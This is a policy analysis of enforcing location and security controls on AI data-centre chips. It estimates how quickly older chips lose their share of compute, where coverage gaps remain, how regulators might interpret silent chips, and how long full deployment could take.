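For PCs, g is close to 1. If owners replace a fifth of their machines each year, d = 0.2 and the legacy share after five years is still 0.8^5, or 33%. The slow decline in Windows 10 machines follows much the same pattern.

The difference comes almost entirely from growth. If no AI chips were retired, the shares with g = 2.5 would be 40%, 16% and 6%, barely higher than before. A government doesn't need to wait for old AI chips to wear out, as it would with PCs, because new ones will soon provide most of the computing power, but this holds only while the industry keeps growing.

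### How long do data-centre chips stay in service?

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips typically last three to six years, though it says in its database that exact figures are "a matter of controversy".

Company accounts point to the longer end. In early 2025 Alphabet and Microsoft were spreading the cost of their servers over six years and Meta over five and a half, while Amazon had just cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. These periods are accounting assumptions, and longer ones raise current reported profits, so they are only weak evidence of when the companies will stop using the chips.

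Chips fail often enough to affect how quickly older ones leave use. During a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 220 interruptions caused by faulty GPUs or their memory. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would cause an interruption each year. Many of these chips could probably return to service after a reset or repair, so the rate of permanent loss should be lower.

Rising rental prices currently give owners little reason to switch off older chips that still work, such as H100s. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% that year. Its *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce it was growing only 3.4-fold.

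Electricity is the main reason to retire a chip early. According to the power ratings in Epoch AI's sales data, an H100 draws 700 watts. To match its computing power, B200s need about 475 watts and A100s about 1,270. A data centre that is short of power could get 2.7 times as much computing from the same electricity by replacing A100s with B200s, but only 1.5 times as much by replacing H100s. The A100s will probably go first, and they are a tiny part of total AI compute.

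The stock is also very young. Of the 53 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026, about 33 million will have been sold that year. If the control started in January 2027, the amount of that compute still in service would depend on lifespan as follows:

| Assumption | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every chip retires in its third year after the year of sale | 87% | 62% | 0% |
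| 10% of old compute retires each year | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| Every chip retires in its sixth year after the year of sale | 100% | 99% | 97% |

A constant 10% retirement rate is therefore a reasonable guess for the first year or two but close to meaningless for the third. The legacy share depends much less on the rate chosen. With g = 2.6 and d = 0.1, it falls to 35% after one year, 12% after two and 4% after three. Even if no chips retired, it would fall to 6% in the third year.

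### What if growth slows?

Growth is the more uncertain input. Epoch AI expected computing capacity to grow two- to threefold a year if spending kept rising by about 70% annually. But it noted that spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year and already took up most of the largest cloud companies' operating profits, and that rapid growth was not guaranteed after 2026. Epoch AI has since found some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

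The last row of this table assumes that spending stops growing after 2026. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the same spending would still buy 43 million H100-equivalents in 2027, 56 million in 2028 and 73 million in 2029. Every row assumes that 10% of existing compute retires each year.

| Growth of total compute | After one year | After two | After three |
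|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 2.6 times a year | 35% | 12% | 4% |
| 2 times a year | 45% | 20% | 9% |
| Spending flat after 2026 | 53% | 31% | 20% |

So if investment slumped, older chips' share of AI compute after three years would be about five times as large as under the recent trend. A slump would also be a bad time to ask struggling cloud companies to scrap working hardware.

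### How Blackwell replaced Hopper

The formula assumes that every new chip has the control from the first day, but in practice a new generation of chips doesn't replace the old one immediately. When Nvidia moved from Hopper to Blackwell, Blackwell made up 41% of the computing power Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2024, when it first shipped in volume. Its share rose to 77%, 87% and 95% over the next three quarters.

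Nvidia's cumulative sales grew from about 3.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of September 2024 to 10.7 million a year later. Chips from generations before Blackwell fell to 46% of the total. They would have fallen to 32% if all the new chips had been Blackwells, but Nvidia also sold another 1.5 million H100-equivalents of Hopper chips. A control introduced with Blackwell would have been about four months behind the formula, a fairly small delay.

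Older chips would shrink more slowly as a share of chips than as a share of computing power. At the end of September 2025, Blackwell made up 54% of all the computing power Nvidia had sold since 2022 but only 25% of the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that in the largest clusters, the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. If the whole stock followed that pattern, the legacy share of chips would be 56%, 32% and 18% after one, two and three years. An inspector who has to visit each chip would still find many old ones after new chips provided most of the computing power.

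By other measures, the legacy share of compute falls faster. Li estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running finished models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, because newer chips improved in memory and networking as well as raw speed. At that rate, legacy chips would provide 20% of the capacity after one year and 4% after two. The legacy share would also fall sooner at the leading developers than elsewhere. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A company growing that fast would have 5% of its compute on legacy chips after two years if it retired 10% of them a year.

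### Makers outside the rule

All these figures assume that the rule covers every maker. Suppose instead that a share u of new compute lacks the control every year. The old uncovered compute dwindles as before, but new uncovered compute keeps arriving:

uncovered share after t years = u + (1 − u) × ((1 − d) ÷ g)^t

The second term shrinks towards zero and the first doesn't change, so the uncovered share settles at u no matter how long the government waits, and faster growth only makes it reach that level sooner.

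Sales in the last quarter of 2025 give realistic values for u. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of compute sold by the five largest suppliers, shows Nvidia at 65.5% and Huawei at about 3%. For a control that applies only to exports, the relevant figure is the share of compute that stays in the United States, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put at 72% since 2022. The table assumes g = 2.6 and d = 0.1.

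| New chips without the control | u | After one year | After two | After three | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 35% | 12% | 4% | 0% |
| Huawei's | 3% | 37% | 15% | 7% | 3% |
| Everyone's except Nvidia's | 34.5% | 57% | 42% | 37% | 34.5% |
| All chips that stay in the United States | 72% | 82% | 75% | 73% | 72% |

The third row is relevant to Nvidia's own location software because Nvidia can't impose conditions on its competitors' customers. Google is the largest of those competitors. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year. Those chips together have about twice the computing power that Voronoi gives for Google in late 2025. A US law could cover Google, Amazon and AMD as easily as Nvidia, so this gap depends on how Congress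 and the Commerce Department write the rule.

The gap in the last row matters less for an export control, because stopping diversion to China doesn't require a location check on a chip that stays in Texas. It would be serious for an international agreement to limit training runs, because most of the compute to be checked would be American.

Huawei's share of global supply, about 3%, understates its importance in China. Its customers are mostly there, and China has about 10% of the world's AI compute, including chips made there. Epoch AI's sales figures give Huawei about 0.7 million H100-equivalents by late 2025, more than a third of a Chinese total of around 2 million. No American rule would put a control on those chips. A control in every new Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon chip could eventually bring the global uncovered share close to 3% and still miss a large part of the compute in China,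 the main target of the export rules.

u is not fixed either. If buyers choose Huawei to avoid American monitoring, or because Beijing tells them to, Huawei's share of new compute will rise, and so will the floor. Supply limits this for now. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the largest in the world.

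### The old chips keep running

Older chips can become a small share of AI compute even while the amount of compute they provide stays large and falls slowly. If the control started in January 2027 and 10% of the legacy compute retired each year, 73% of the original 53 million H100-equivalents would still be running three years later. Those 39 million would be only 4% of total AI compute, but almost twice what the whole world had bought by the end of 2025 and about 22 times what OpenAI was using then.

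If AI compute grows 2.6-fold a year, delaying the control from 2027 to 2028 would raise the amount of legacy compute at the start from 53 million to about 138 million H100-equivalents. About 100 million of those would still be running three years later. The legacy share after three years would be the same for either start date, because it is measured from when the control starts.

What could someone do with old chips? An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. Over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), 29,000 H100s would deliver:

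29,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 10^26 operations

This is ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. In theory, 39 million H100-equivalents could do about 1,300 such runs at the same time. Their owners have spread them over many data centres and use most of them for other work, but a group that wanted to avoid a control would need only one cluster. The smuggled chips alone could supply 16 clusters of that size if 73% of the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's central smuggling estimate survived.

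It is harder to say whether a run of 10^26 operations will still matter in three years. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the trend continued for three more years, the largest runs would use 125 times as much, and a run of 10^26 would be about 1/600 of their size. By this measure, old chips lose importance even faster than they lose their share of compute, because training runs have been growing faster than the total stock of compute. Training runs can't outgrow the stock indefinitely, because the leading developers would eventually need all the compute there is.

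Better algorithms, however, would keep older chips useful for longer. Epoch AI expects smaller and cheaper models to match today's best ones quickly. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after three years the same 29,000 H100s could train a model that would take 27 × 10^26 operations with today's methods. That is more than five times what Grok 4 used, so the chips' owner could build a model more capable than any that existed when the control was introduced.

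Which of these trends matters depends on the policy's goal. A government that wants to keep a rival from matching the newest models can probably stop worrying about older chips within a few years, as long as frontier training runs keep growing. But if it wants to keep a particular dangerous ability out of everyone's reach, a fixed stock of older chips becomes more of a problem each year until the chips fail or their owners scrap them.

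## What can be enforced while older chips remain in use?

A government can enforce location rules on many older AI chips, but mostly on those whose owners cooperate or still need something from the manufacturer. A chip that smugglers have already moved, or that its owner keeps offline, may never receive a location check. Partial coverage is enough to find smugglers and raise their costs, but it falls far short of what a binding limit on training runs would need.

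### Which older chips can run a location check?

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence works with Hopper chips (the H100 and H200), Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin, according to Converge Digest, which doesn't list the older A100. But Nvidia's installation guide says only Blackwell and newer GPUs support attestation in this software. A Blackwell chip can therefore sign a statement with its own key, while a report from an H100 depends on software that the server's owner controls.

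Fleet Intelligence requests signatures only from chips outside confidential mode, where Hopper doesn't yet support them. This seems to be a software limitation rather than a hardware one. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* lists the H100 and H200 alongside the B200 for confidential computing, which relies on signed statements, and Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the procedure as identical on Hopper and Blackwell. The H100 already has a signing key, so Nvidia could probably bring signed checks to Hopper with an update. That would matter for the roughly 4 million Hopper GPUs it has shipped outside China.

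### Options for chips already in use

| Option | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Add a check by software or firmware update | A signed update, a network connection and an owner who installs it | Smuggled and offline chips, and unsupported models |
| Register chips by serial number | Sales records and a duty to report transfers | Chips that vanished before the register opened |
| Inspect sites | Inspectors, money and permission to enter | Sites that nobody has declared |
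| Make updates, repairs or new chips depend on compliance | A manufacturer willing to turn customers away | Owners who can manage without the manufacturer |
| Relocate or buy back old chips | Monitored space, or a great deal of money | Owners with a better offer, or something to hide |
| Exempt old chips until a set date | A deadline that holds | All of them, until that date |

An update is the cheapest option, and it shouldn't reduce honest owners' privacy much. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that timing checks don't reveal a chip's exact location or the data it is processing. But somebody has to install the update. An administrator installs Fleet Intelligence on the server and can presumably remove it. Firmware would be harder to remove, but the owner of a smuggled H100 can keep the old version, and the chip will run as fast as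 before.

A register can reveal missing chips even if the chips report nothing. Nvidia knows how many it sold, so if every legitimate owner had to declare what they hold, the shortfall would show roughly how many had disappeared, much as Nvidia's count at Megaspeed's sites did for one company. It would be harder to tell which reseller lost them. A serial number identifies a chip only if nobody can copy it. The hardware fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose might help with older chips that can't sign reports, but someone would have to record each chip's fingerprint while an honest owner still had it.

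Inspections cost much more. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends reserving them for high-risk exports, partly because BIS, the US export control agency, has a small budget and outdated technology. Private auditors could do some of the work, but BIS has no system for accrediting them. Video tours are cheaper than in-person visits, but a chip owner can stage one or use AI to fake the feed.

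Manufacturers can probably best enforce controls on older chips by making new orders conditional on compliance. A cloud company cares less about the warranty on an ageing H100 than about its place in the queue for new chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia now asks for customer lists before it allocates chips, and can take chips back if a data centre runs late. Nvidia could use the same power to require location checks on every older chip a customer owns. It's unclear how far Nvidia will go, since Voltgrid News found that it hadn't said what would happen to neoclouds that decline Fleet Intelligence. Withholding security updates would be a worse option, because it would expose the customers' tenants to hackers.

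Governments can apply the same pressure through export permissions. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, US rules from early 2025 made one kind of authorisation depend on whether the buyer could show that chips hadn't left the approved country. The Commerce Department abandoned those rules in May 2025, before they had much chance to work.

Buying back old chips on a large scale would be extremely expensive. The same proposal values 1,700 H100s at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. At that price, a million chips would cost $25 billion, and the entire $450 million that the administration requested for BIS for 2027 would buy only 18,000. Used chips might be cheaper, but rising rental prices make owners less willing to sell, and a guaranteed government buyer would push prices up further. Smugglers who can charge Chinese customers a premium wouldn't sell to the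 government at all. Moving old chips into monitored data centres costs less because the owners keep them, but the owners would have to accept the disruption and the monitoring.

The remaining option is exemptions, which governments will probably use whatever else they do. The BIS rule on remote access already contains one, giving data centres over its limit until 17 February 2027 to comply. An exemption for old AI chips would matter less each year as their share of total compute shrank. But governments could postpone the deadline, as Microsoft did for Windows 10.

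Exemptions by quantity have a different weakness, which is that a buyer can split its purchases among front companies. The early 2025 US rules let each company in a partly restricted country receive up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year without a licence, with no limit for the country as a whole. Eighteen front companies could have acquired 30,600 chips in a year, slightly more than the 29,000 needed for a 100-day training run of 10^26 operations.

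### CSET's comparison of location checks

In a September 2026 CSET report, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compare ways to locate a chip and sort them into five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and ping-based timing.

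They then judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. As Feldgoise told Tavenner, the others all failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

This standard is stricter than Avellar's, which counts a method as useful if it makes evasion more expensive. Avellar includes video inspections as a cheap second step when a ping looks odd, while CSET would not let a company rely on them. Both positions are reasonable, because a video that a criminal could fake may still clear up many innocent cases but shouldn't be the only evidence that a chip is where it should be. Inventory tools shouldn't be the only evidence either. This could soon matter in law, since the defence bill would accept "inventory monitoring", according to one press summary.

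The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that passed, inspections and ping-based checks. For each scenario, they modelled what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Inspections didn't detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario.

The result is plausible because an inspector has to travel to a site whether or not anything is missing, while a server can ping one more chip for almost nothing. CSET expects the advantage of pings to grow as companies deploy more chips. But the 10 million runs aren't independent evidence, because they all use the same model. If the model's estimate of how often smugglers could fool a ping is too low, every scenario has the same error. Counting detections per dollar also gives a missed ping the same weight as an inspector's discovery of an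 empty rack, which is much better evidence. CSET therefore wants both methods, with pings to find leads and inspections to follow them up.

The cost of a ping-based system is uncertain. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million for several years. CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". The servers may well be cheap, but someone would also have to maintain the register, contact owners and investigate missing chips.

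CSET would start by letting companies choose any method that passed the four tests, and BIS could require the best one after a trial period. A single body would know where each chip was supposed to be, even after several sales, so a dishonest reseller couldn't break the chain of records by failing to report. CSET also wants an independent organisation certified by BIS to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Fleet Intelligence doesn't fit this model well, because Nvidia supplies both the chips and the service that checks them, and earns money from the customers it would have to report.

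The authors concede that the limits of location checks reduce their "ultimate net value". Pings are accurate only to about 20 miles, and they cannot show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* also stresses this second problem. The article's other argument, that tracking is infeasible at scale, is much weaker now that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Checks on customers' identity and ownership can help to show who the users are, but Avellar warns that these checks screen customers before a sale and do not monitor them continuously.

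Pings also offer limited visibility during shipping and storage, before anyone has installed the chip, as Avellar notes. This gap matters because a smuggler may divert a chip before it reaches the data centre named on the paperwork.

### What does silence prove?

A chip that doesn't respond to a ping might be in China, but it might also be in storage, awaiting repair, or running in a data centre kept offline for security.

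Suppose that a regulator has one million chips on its register. Smugglers have diverted 2% of them, and those chips never answer. Of the remaining 980,000, 3% also fail to answer, for innocent reasons:

diverted and silent: 1,000,000 × 0.02 = 20,000

innocent and silent: 980,000 × 0.03 = 29,400

share of silent chips that are diverted: 20,000 ÷ 49,400 ≈ 40%

Before the check, a chip had a 2% chance of having been diverted. Silence raises that to 40%, which easily justifies an investigation but doesn't prove a violation. A regulator that fined the owner of every silent chip for smuggling would be wrong about 60% of the chips.

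The answer depends heavily on how common smuggling is. If smugglers had diverted only 0.2% of the chips, the silent chips would include 2,000 diverted ones and 29,940 others, so the diverted share would fall to about 6%. Smuggling rates probably vary widely between countries and resellers, so the regulator should treat silence from a reseller with a bad record more seriously than silence from a national laboratory.

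Waiting also helps, because innocent problems tend to get fixed while a smuggled chip stays silent. If nine in ten of the innocent chips in the first example came back within a month, only 2,940 innocent chips would still be silent, and 87% of all the silent chips would be diverted ones. However, waiting would give smugglers an extra month to move the chips or hide the evidence. The regulator could also look for patterns. If 500 chips in the same building go silent on the same day, they have either lost their network connection or been moved together, and a phone call and a visit should show which.

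The law can make a chip's silence easier to act on by requiring the owner to explain it. An owner who ignored the regulator's letters for 30 days would then have broken a rule, even if nobody could show where the chip had gone. Data centres that are deliberately offline would need another way to comply, and CAIS Action Fund points to periodic on-site audits.

A normal answer also doesn't prove that a chip wasn't smuggled. If a smuggler extracted a chip's key or deceived the timing check, that chip would be counted among the 950,600 in the example that answered normally.

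### Is it enough for tampering to leave traces?

Inspections could also support controls against a much stronger opponent, a government willing to open its own chips. No one has shown that a chip can resist a state laboratory indefinitely, so supporters of tamper evidence, including Ansari, settle for chips that show when someone has opened them.

The arithmetic is in their favour. If inspectors choose chips at random and tampering always leaves visible traces:

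chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − share tampered with)^(number inspected)

If a state has altered 1% of its chips, inspecting a random sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. The chance is practically the same whether the state has 100,000 chips or 10 million. If it has declared a million chips and altered the 29,000 it needs for a run of 10^26 operations, a sample of about 100 gives the same chance. A laboratory might be able to open any chip, but to avoid detection it would have to restore tens of thousands of them well enough to fool an expert.

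The H100 has no tamper-evident enclosure, so for older chips the seal would have to go on the server or the cabinet. Nuclear inspectors already use numbered seals on containers and equipment. AI servers are harder to keep sealed because GPUs fail often and technicians need to reach them. Each repair would break a seal and need a record, and a state could invent repairs to hide tampering.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors have a complete list of chips and can check any of them at short notice. A rival government might refuse such access because it is cheating, or because the chips are at a military site or hold commercial secrets. A refusal, like a chip's failure to report, is therefore grounds for suspicion but not proof of cheating.

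Refusing an inspection can still lead to penalties. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced that it could put foreign companies on a restricted list if their government prevented an inspection for 60 days. The threat works when the country wants to keep buying chips, but less well when it already has enough or makes its own.

The harder problem is how quickly a state could act after expelling inspectors. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors at the end of 2002 and first tested a bomb almost four years later, which left time for diplomacy, although it failed. A government that expelled chip inspectors could finish a large training run in 100 days. An expiring licence inside a tamper-resistant chip would keep restricting the chip's use after the inspectors left, at least until someone broke the protection, while a seal would not prevent any use. Tamper evidence is the more realistic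 standard for states that will keep letting inspectors in. For states that might expel them, a treaty would also need some tamper resistance, perhaps only enough to last a few months.

### Which aims can tolerate gaps?

Checks can give investigators useful leads even when many chips aren't covered, because each chip that joins the system adds a place to look. If checks covered only half of the exported chips, a single silent batch could still lead investigators to a reseller who had diverted many more. Staffing is likely to be the limit. BIS already struggles to use its existing methods, and a list of 49,400 silent chips is of little use to an agency that can investigate only a few sites a month.

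Partial coverage also raises smugglers' costs, though by less than the controlled chips' share of the market suggests. Smugglers can choose chips that lack the control, as cryptocurrency miners did by seeking out unrestricted graphics cards. While unmonitored H100s are plentiful, a control on newer chips costs a smuggler roughly the difference in value between the two generations. That cost should rise as the older chips wear out and fall further behind, so partial coverage will hinder smuggling more in its third year than in its first.

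A binding cap on training is harder to enforce, because a single hidden cluster can break it. If a control started in January 2027, about 39 million H100-equivalents of older compute could still be running three years later. Even if registration and updates reached 99.9% of it, the remaining 39,000 H100-equivalents would be more than enough for a training run of 10^26 operations.

In practice someone would have to bring those chips together, and a large site is easier for inspectors to find than an individual chip. A cluster of 29,000 H100s needs about 40 megawatts, including servers and cooling, which is hard to hide from an electricity company. Inspectors might therefore be able to enforce a cap if they found nearly every large site, even if they missed thousands of scattered chips. But they would need to find those sites in every country with enough chips, including countries that refuse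 inspections, and developers are getting better at training models across many smaller sites.

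## How long would full deployment take?

By the end of 2029, software location checks will probably run on most of the Nvidia AI chips legally in use outside the United States and China. Tamper-evident security could be standard in new American-designed chips between 2030 and 2032 if Nvidia or the US government decides by the end of 2028 to require it. Putting hardened licences or meters on most of the world's AI compute would take until between 2032 and 2040, and would need a law that covers chips inside the United States as well as exports.

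These ranges are this report's own estimates. They combine published estimates of engineering time with how long similar steps took for older hardware. Both are a fairly good guide to how long the work takes once someone has committed to it, but a poor guide to when anyone will commit.

### Published estimates

Published figures range from one year to twelve, largely because they measure different things. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the one-year figure.

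| Source | What it times | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Developing adequate hardware security for AI chips | 18 months to 4 years |
| Ansari, citing the CNAS report | The same, plus 4 years for wide deployment | 5.5 to 8 years |
| Scher and Thiergart | Adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips or servers | 1 to 3 years |
| Scher and Thiergart | Making more secure new chips and saturating the stock with them | 2 to 5 years |
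| Petrie and Aarne | Building FlexHEG into new chips and displacing the old ones at the frontier | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
| *Can hardware save us from software* | Tamper-proof chips in all major data centres | 6 to 12 years |
| *Can hardware save us from software* | Tamper-evident parts fitted to existing hardware | 3 to 8 years |

CNAS estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to harden security features that their chips mostly have already. The report's summary gives no deployment time, but Ansari attributes a further four years for deployment to the same report. *Can hardware save us from software* cites the report as allowing four to eight years to develop fully tamper-proof chips. These readings may be compatible, because CNAS considers three levels of hostility from a chip's owner, and the four-to-eight-year figure is probably for the most hostile. 18 months is therefore probably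 the wrong figure for the time needed to keep out a government laboratory.

Petrie and Aarne show their arithmetic:

1 to 4 years to change all leading designs + 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older chips = 3.7 to 7.9 years

The design figure is rough because Nvidia doesn't publish its engineering schedules, though some sources put a major architectural change at three years. The displacement figure relies on Epoch AI's data on how long an old generation stays useful for frontier development.

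Scher and Thiergart's estimates are shorter partly because they assume strong government support. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, makes a similar assumption. It concludes that countries could verify rules on data-centre AI "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes puts separate verification hardware in the data centre, so countries wouldn't have to wait for new AI chips.

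The general agreement on several years is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates are not independent. Two of the sources in the table take their development times from CNAS, and Onni Aarne co-wrote both the CNAS report and the FlexHEG estimate. None of the sources had a finished example to draw on either. *Can hardware save us from software* describes its dates as feasible rather than likely, and adds about a year for governments to write the policy first.

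### How much of the work has started?

Work on location checks is well advanced, since Nvidia already has a product that customers use. The H100 and later chips have keys, secure boot and attestation, which designers of stronger controls could build on.

Progress on protection against the owner is much harder to find. FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024, but *Can hardware save us from software* found no active FlexHEG projects by early 2026. Of the two startups it mentions, Tamper Sec is developing physical defences that fit existing servers, and Earendil is working on hardware that destroys itself when someone tampers with it. It is unclear how their products compare with what CNAS had in mind.

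CNAS's timeline starts when leading firms put in serious effort. No large chip designer has announced a hardened licence or meter for governance, so as far as outsiders can tell, that timeline hasn't started. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build before 2030, but the 2027 target now looks unachievable.

### The stages and their records

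| Stage | What the record offers | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Law or company decision | Nvidia's location software, from optional to announced requirement | 1 year |
| | The Chip Security Act, from first draft to a final rule at the end of 2027 | 2 years 7 months |
| Standard | Apple's enclave, which needed no open standard | None |
| | The TPM, from alliance to version 1.2 | 4 years |
| Chip design | Intel SGX, from specification to first product | 2 years |
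| | Published estimates for AI chips | 1 to 4 years |
| Production | Blackwell, from first volume quarter to 95% of Nvidia's sales | 9 months |
| | The H100's confidential computing, from first chips to general release | About 18 months |
| Replacement of the stock | AI compute at recent growth, to pass half | Under 1 year |
| | iPhones, from the first enclave | At most 4 years |
| | Business PCs, from Microsoft's 2016 rule | At most 6 years |
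| Condition of use | Nvidia's location software, with the decision itself | None |
| | Windows, from a rule for new PCs to a rule for the operating system | 5 years |

If the stages run one after another, the fastest figures add up to a little under four years and the slowest to about 23. The TPM took 22 years from the alliance of 1999 to Windows 11. The stages can overlap, so neither total is a forecast, but the gap between them comes more from the time people take to agree on a standard and reach a decision than from engineering. A company that controls its product can skip the standard and decide in a year, while a group of companies or governments may need most of a decade for both steps.

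Government often moves more slowly than the Chip Security Act's timetable implies. The US National Academies report that a new policy on microelectronics across the Defense Department can take up to two years to write and another two to implement. A lack of standards could also cause delays. Petrie and colleagues point out that no existing standard covers tamper protection suitable for AI chips, so a government that wanted to require it would have no standard to cite. The June text of the Act would have the Commerce Department develop incentives for the whole industry to adopt security mechanisms (Huizenga 2026), which might help, but incentives alone wouldn't supply the missing standard.

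Replacement is where AI chips differ most from PCs. At recent rates of growth and retirement, older chips' share of compute shrinks to 0.9 ÷ 2.6 of its previous value each year. After the four years that Ansari cites, it would be:

(0.9 ÷ 2.6)^4 ≈ 1.4%

Four years is therefore about right for a treaty that needs to cover almost every chip, but far too long if the goal is only to cover most compute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that rules can work without universal coverage by governing new compute as it enters use. That standard is reasonable for frontier training but poor for a hidden cluster of old chips, which it would not cover.

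### Three forecasts

| Control | Milestone | Range | Confidence in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software location checks | Running on most Nvidia AI chips legally in use outside the US and China | Mid-2027 to end of 2029 | 60% |
| Tamper-evident security | Standard in new AI chips from American designers | Early 2030 to end of 2032 | 60%, if someone decides to require it by the end of 2028 |
| Hardened licences or meters | Required on most of the world's AI compute | Early 2032 to early 2040 | 50%, if a US law covering domestic chips passes by the end of 2030 |

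The conditions matter more than the percentages that follow them. The chance of a decision on tamper evidence by the end of 2028 is perhaps one in three, and the chance of the domestic licensing law by the end of 2030 is about one in ten. Both are judgements based on little more than the slow progress so far.

**Location checks.** Nvidia has the software, but it covers only a small part of the chips in question. A rough count for the end of 2026 takes the 53 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide, the 28% outside the United States, the 10% in China and Nvidia's 63% share:

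53 million × (0.28 − 0.10) × 0.63 ≈ 6 million H100-equivalents

If the average chip equals two H100s, that is about 3 million GPUs. Covering most of them means running the check on more than 1.5 million, roughly 15 times as many as Fleet Intelligence had reached by the start of December. Nvidia's share is probably higher abroad than at home, so the gap may be larger.

Installing software on that many chips isn't especially hard. Nvidia is also preparing to enforce its rule. Martin reports that it has a new team for national security and global intelligence, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, reports physical checks at customers' sites. The early end of the range assumes that the requirement takes effect within months and that larger cloud companies join in. The late end assumes that the Commerce Department misses its end-of-2027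 deadline by a year and then gives owners another year to comply. The department could also move faster than the bill demands, since the deadlines only set the latest dates allowed, as Rehman notes.

The main reason for stopping at 60% is that American cloud companies own many of the data centres abroad. Nvidia's rule for neoclouds doesn't cover these companies, and under the June text they might only have to certify that they control their chips. If the department accepts that certification everywhere, location checks could cover less than half of the chips indefinitely, even if everyone follows the rules.

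**Tamper evidence in new chips.** Suppose the decision comes between mid-2027 and the end of 2028. Design takes 18 months to three years, a little less than the CNAS range because tamper evidence is easier than tamper-proofing, and production takes another year:

mid-2027 + 1.5 years + 1 year = start of 2030

end of 2028 + 3 years + 1 year = end of 2032

Most compute would follow within about another year if growth continued. The Chip Security Act alone would be too slow to meet the condition, because its second stage gives the department until about the end of 2030 to require stronger controls. An earlier decision would have to come from Nvidia, a large buyer such as the US military, or a separate law.

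Inspectors might get something useful sooner by adding security to hardware that already exists. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network interface card, which connects a server to the others in its cluster, with a secure version that another company could make. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the work would take one to three years, so a programme that started in the same period could finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2031. However, parts added after manufacture have to be installed, and they are easier to separate from the chip.

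Cost probably won't be the obstacle to full deployment. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would tolerate a price increase of 1–2% normally and 5% if regulation required it. On a $30,000 chip, that is $300 to $600, or $1,500 under regulation. A seal and a few sensors might fit in that budget, but nobody has published a price for an enclosure made in the millions.

**Licences and meters.** The simplest calculation starts serious development in January 2027 and adds the CNAS interval and the four years for deployment:

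January 2027 + 18 months + 4 years = July 2032

January 2027 + 4 years + 4 years = January 2035

Nothing suggests that any leading firm will start in January 2027. A start between 2028 and 2031 is more realistic even if the law passes. Two years is a fair minimum for design, because a faulty licence check can stop a paying customer's chips, a risk that Petrie acknowledges, and designers will want to test it thoroughly. The slow case allows five years, which is the CNAS maximum plus a year to correct whatever outside testers find. Production takes a year, and replacement takes between one and three:

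start of 2028 + 2 + 1 + 1 = start of 2032

start of 2031 + 5 + 1 + 3 = start of 2040

The law would have to cover domestic chips because about 72% of new compute stays in the United States. Hardened licences or meters have perhaps a 10% chance of covering most compute by 2040, including the possibility that governments act later and then move fast.

### Why AI chips could be faster

A handful of companies design nearly all the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes most of them. CNAS concludes that only a few allied countries would need to coordinate to get controls into every cutting-edge chip. By contrast, the TPM's supporters had to persuade dozens of PC makers, each with its own firmware.

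Nvidia can also impose terms on customers without waiting for a law, as with the partner rule that Tom's Hardware reported from Southeast Asia. This leverage shortens the decision and condition-of-use stages, and it is the main reason the location forecast is measured in months and years instead of decades. It doesn't shorten chip design, and Nvidia probably wouldn't use it to impose a licence that its customers hated.

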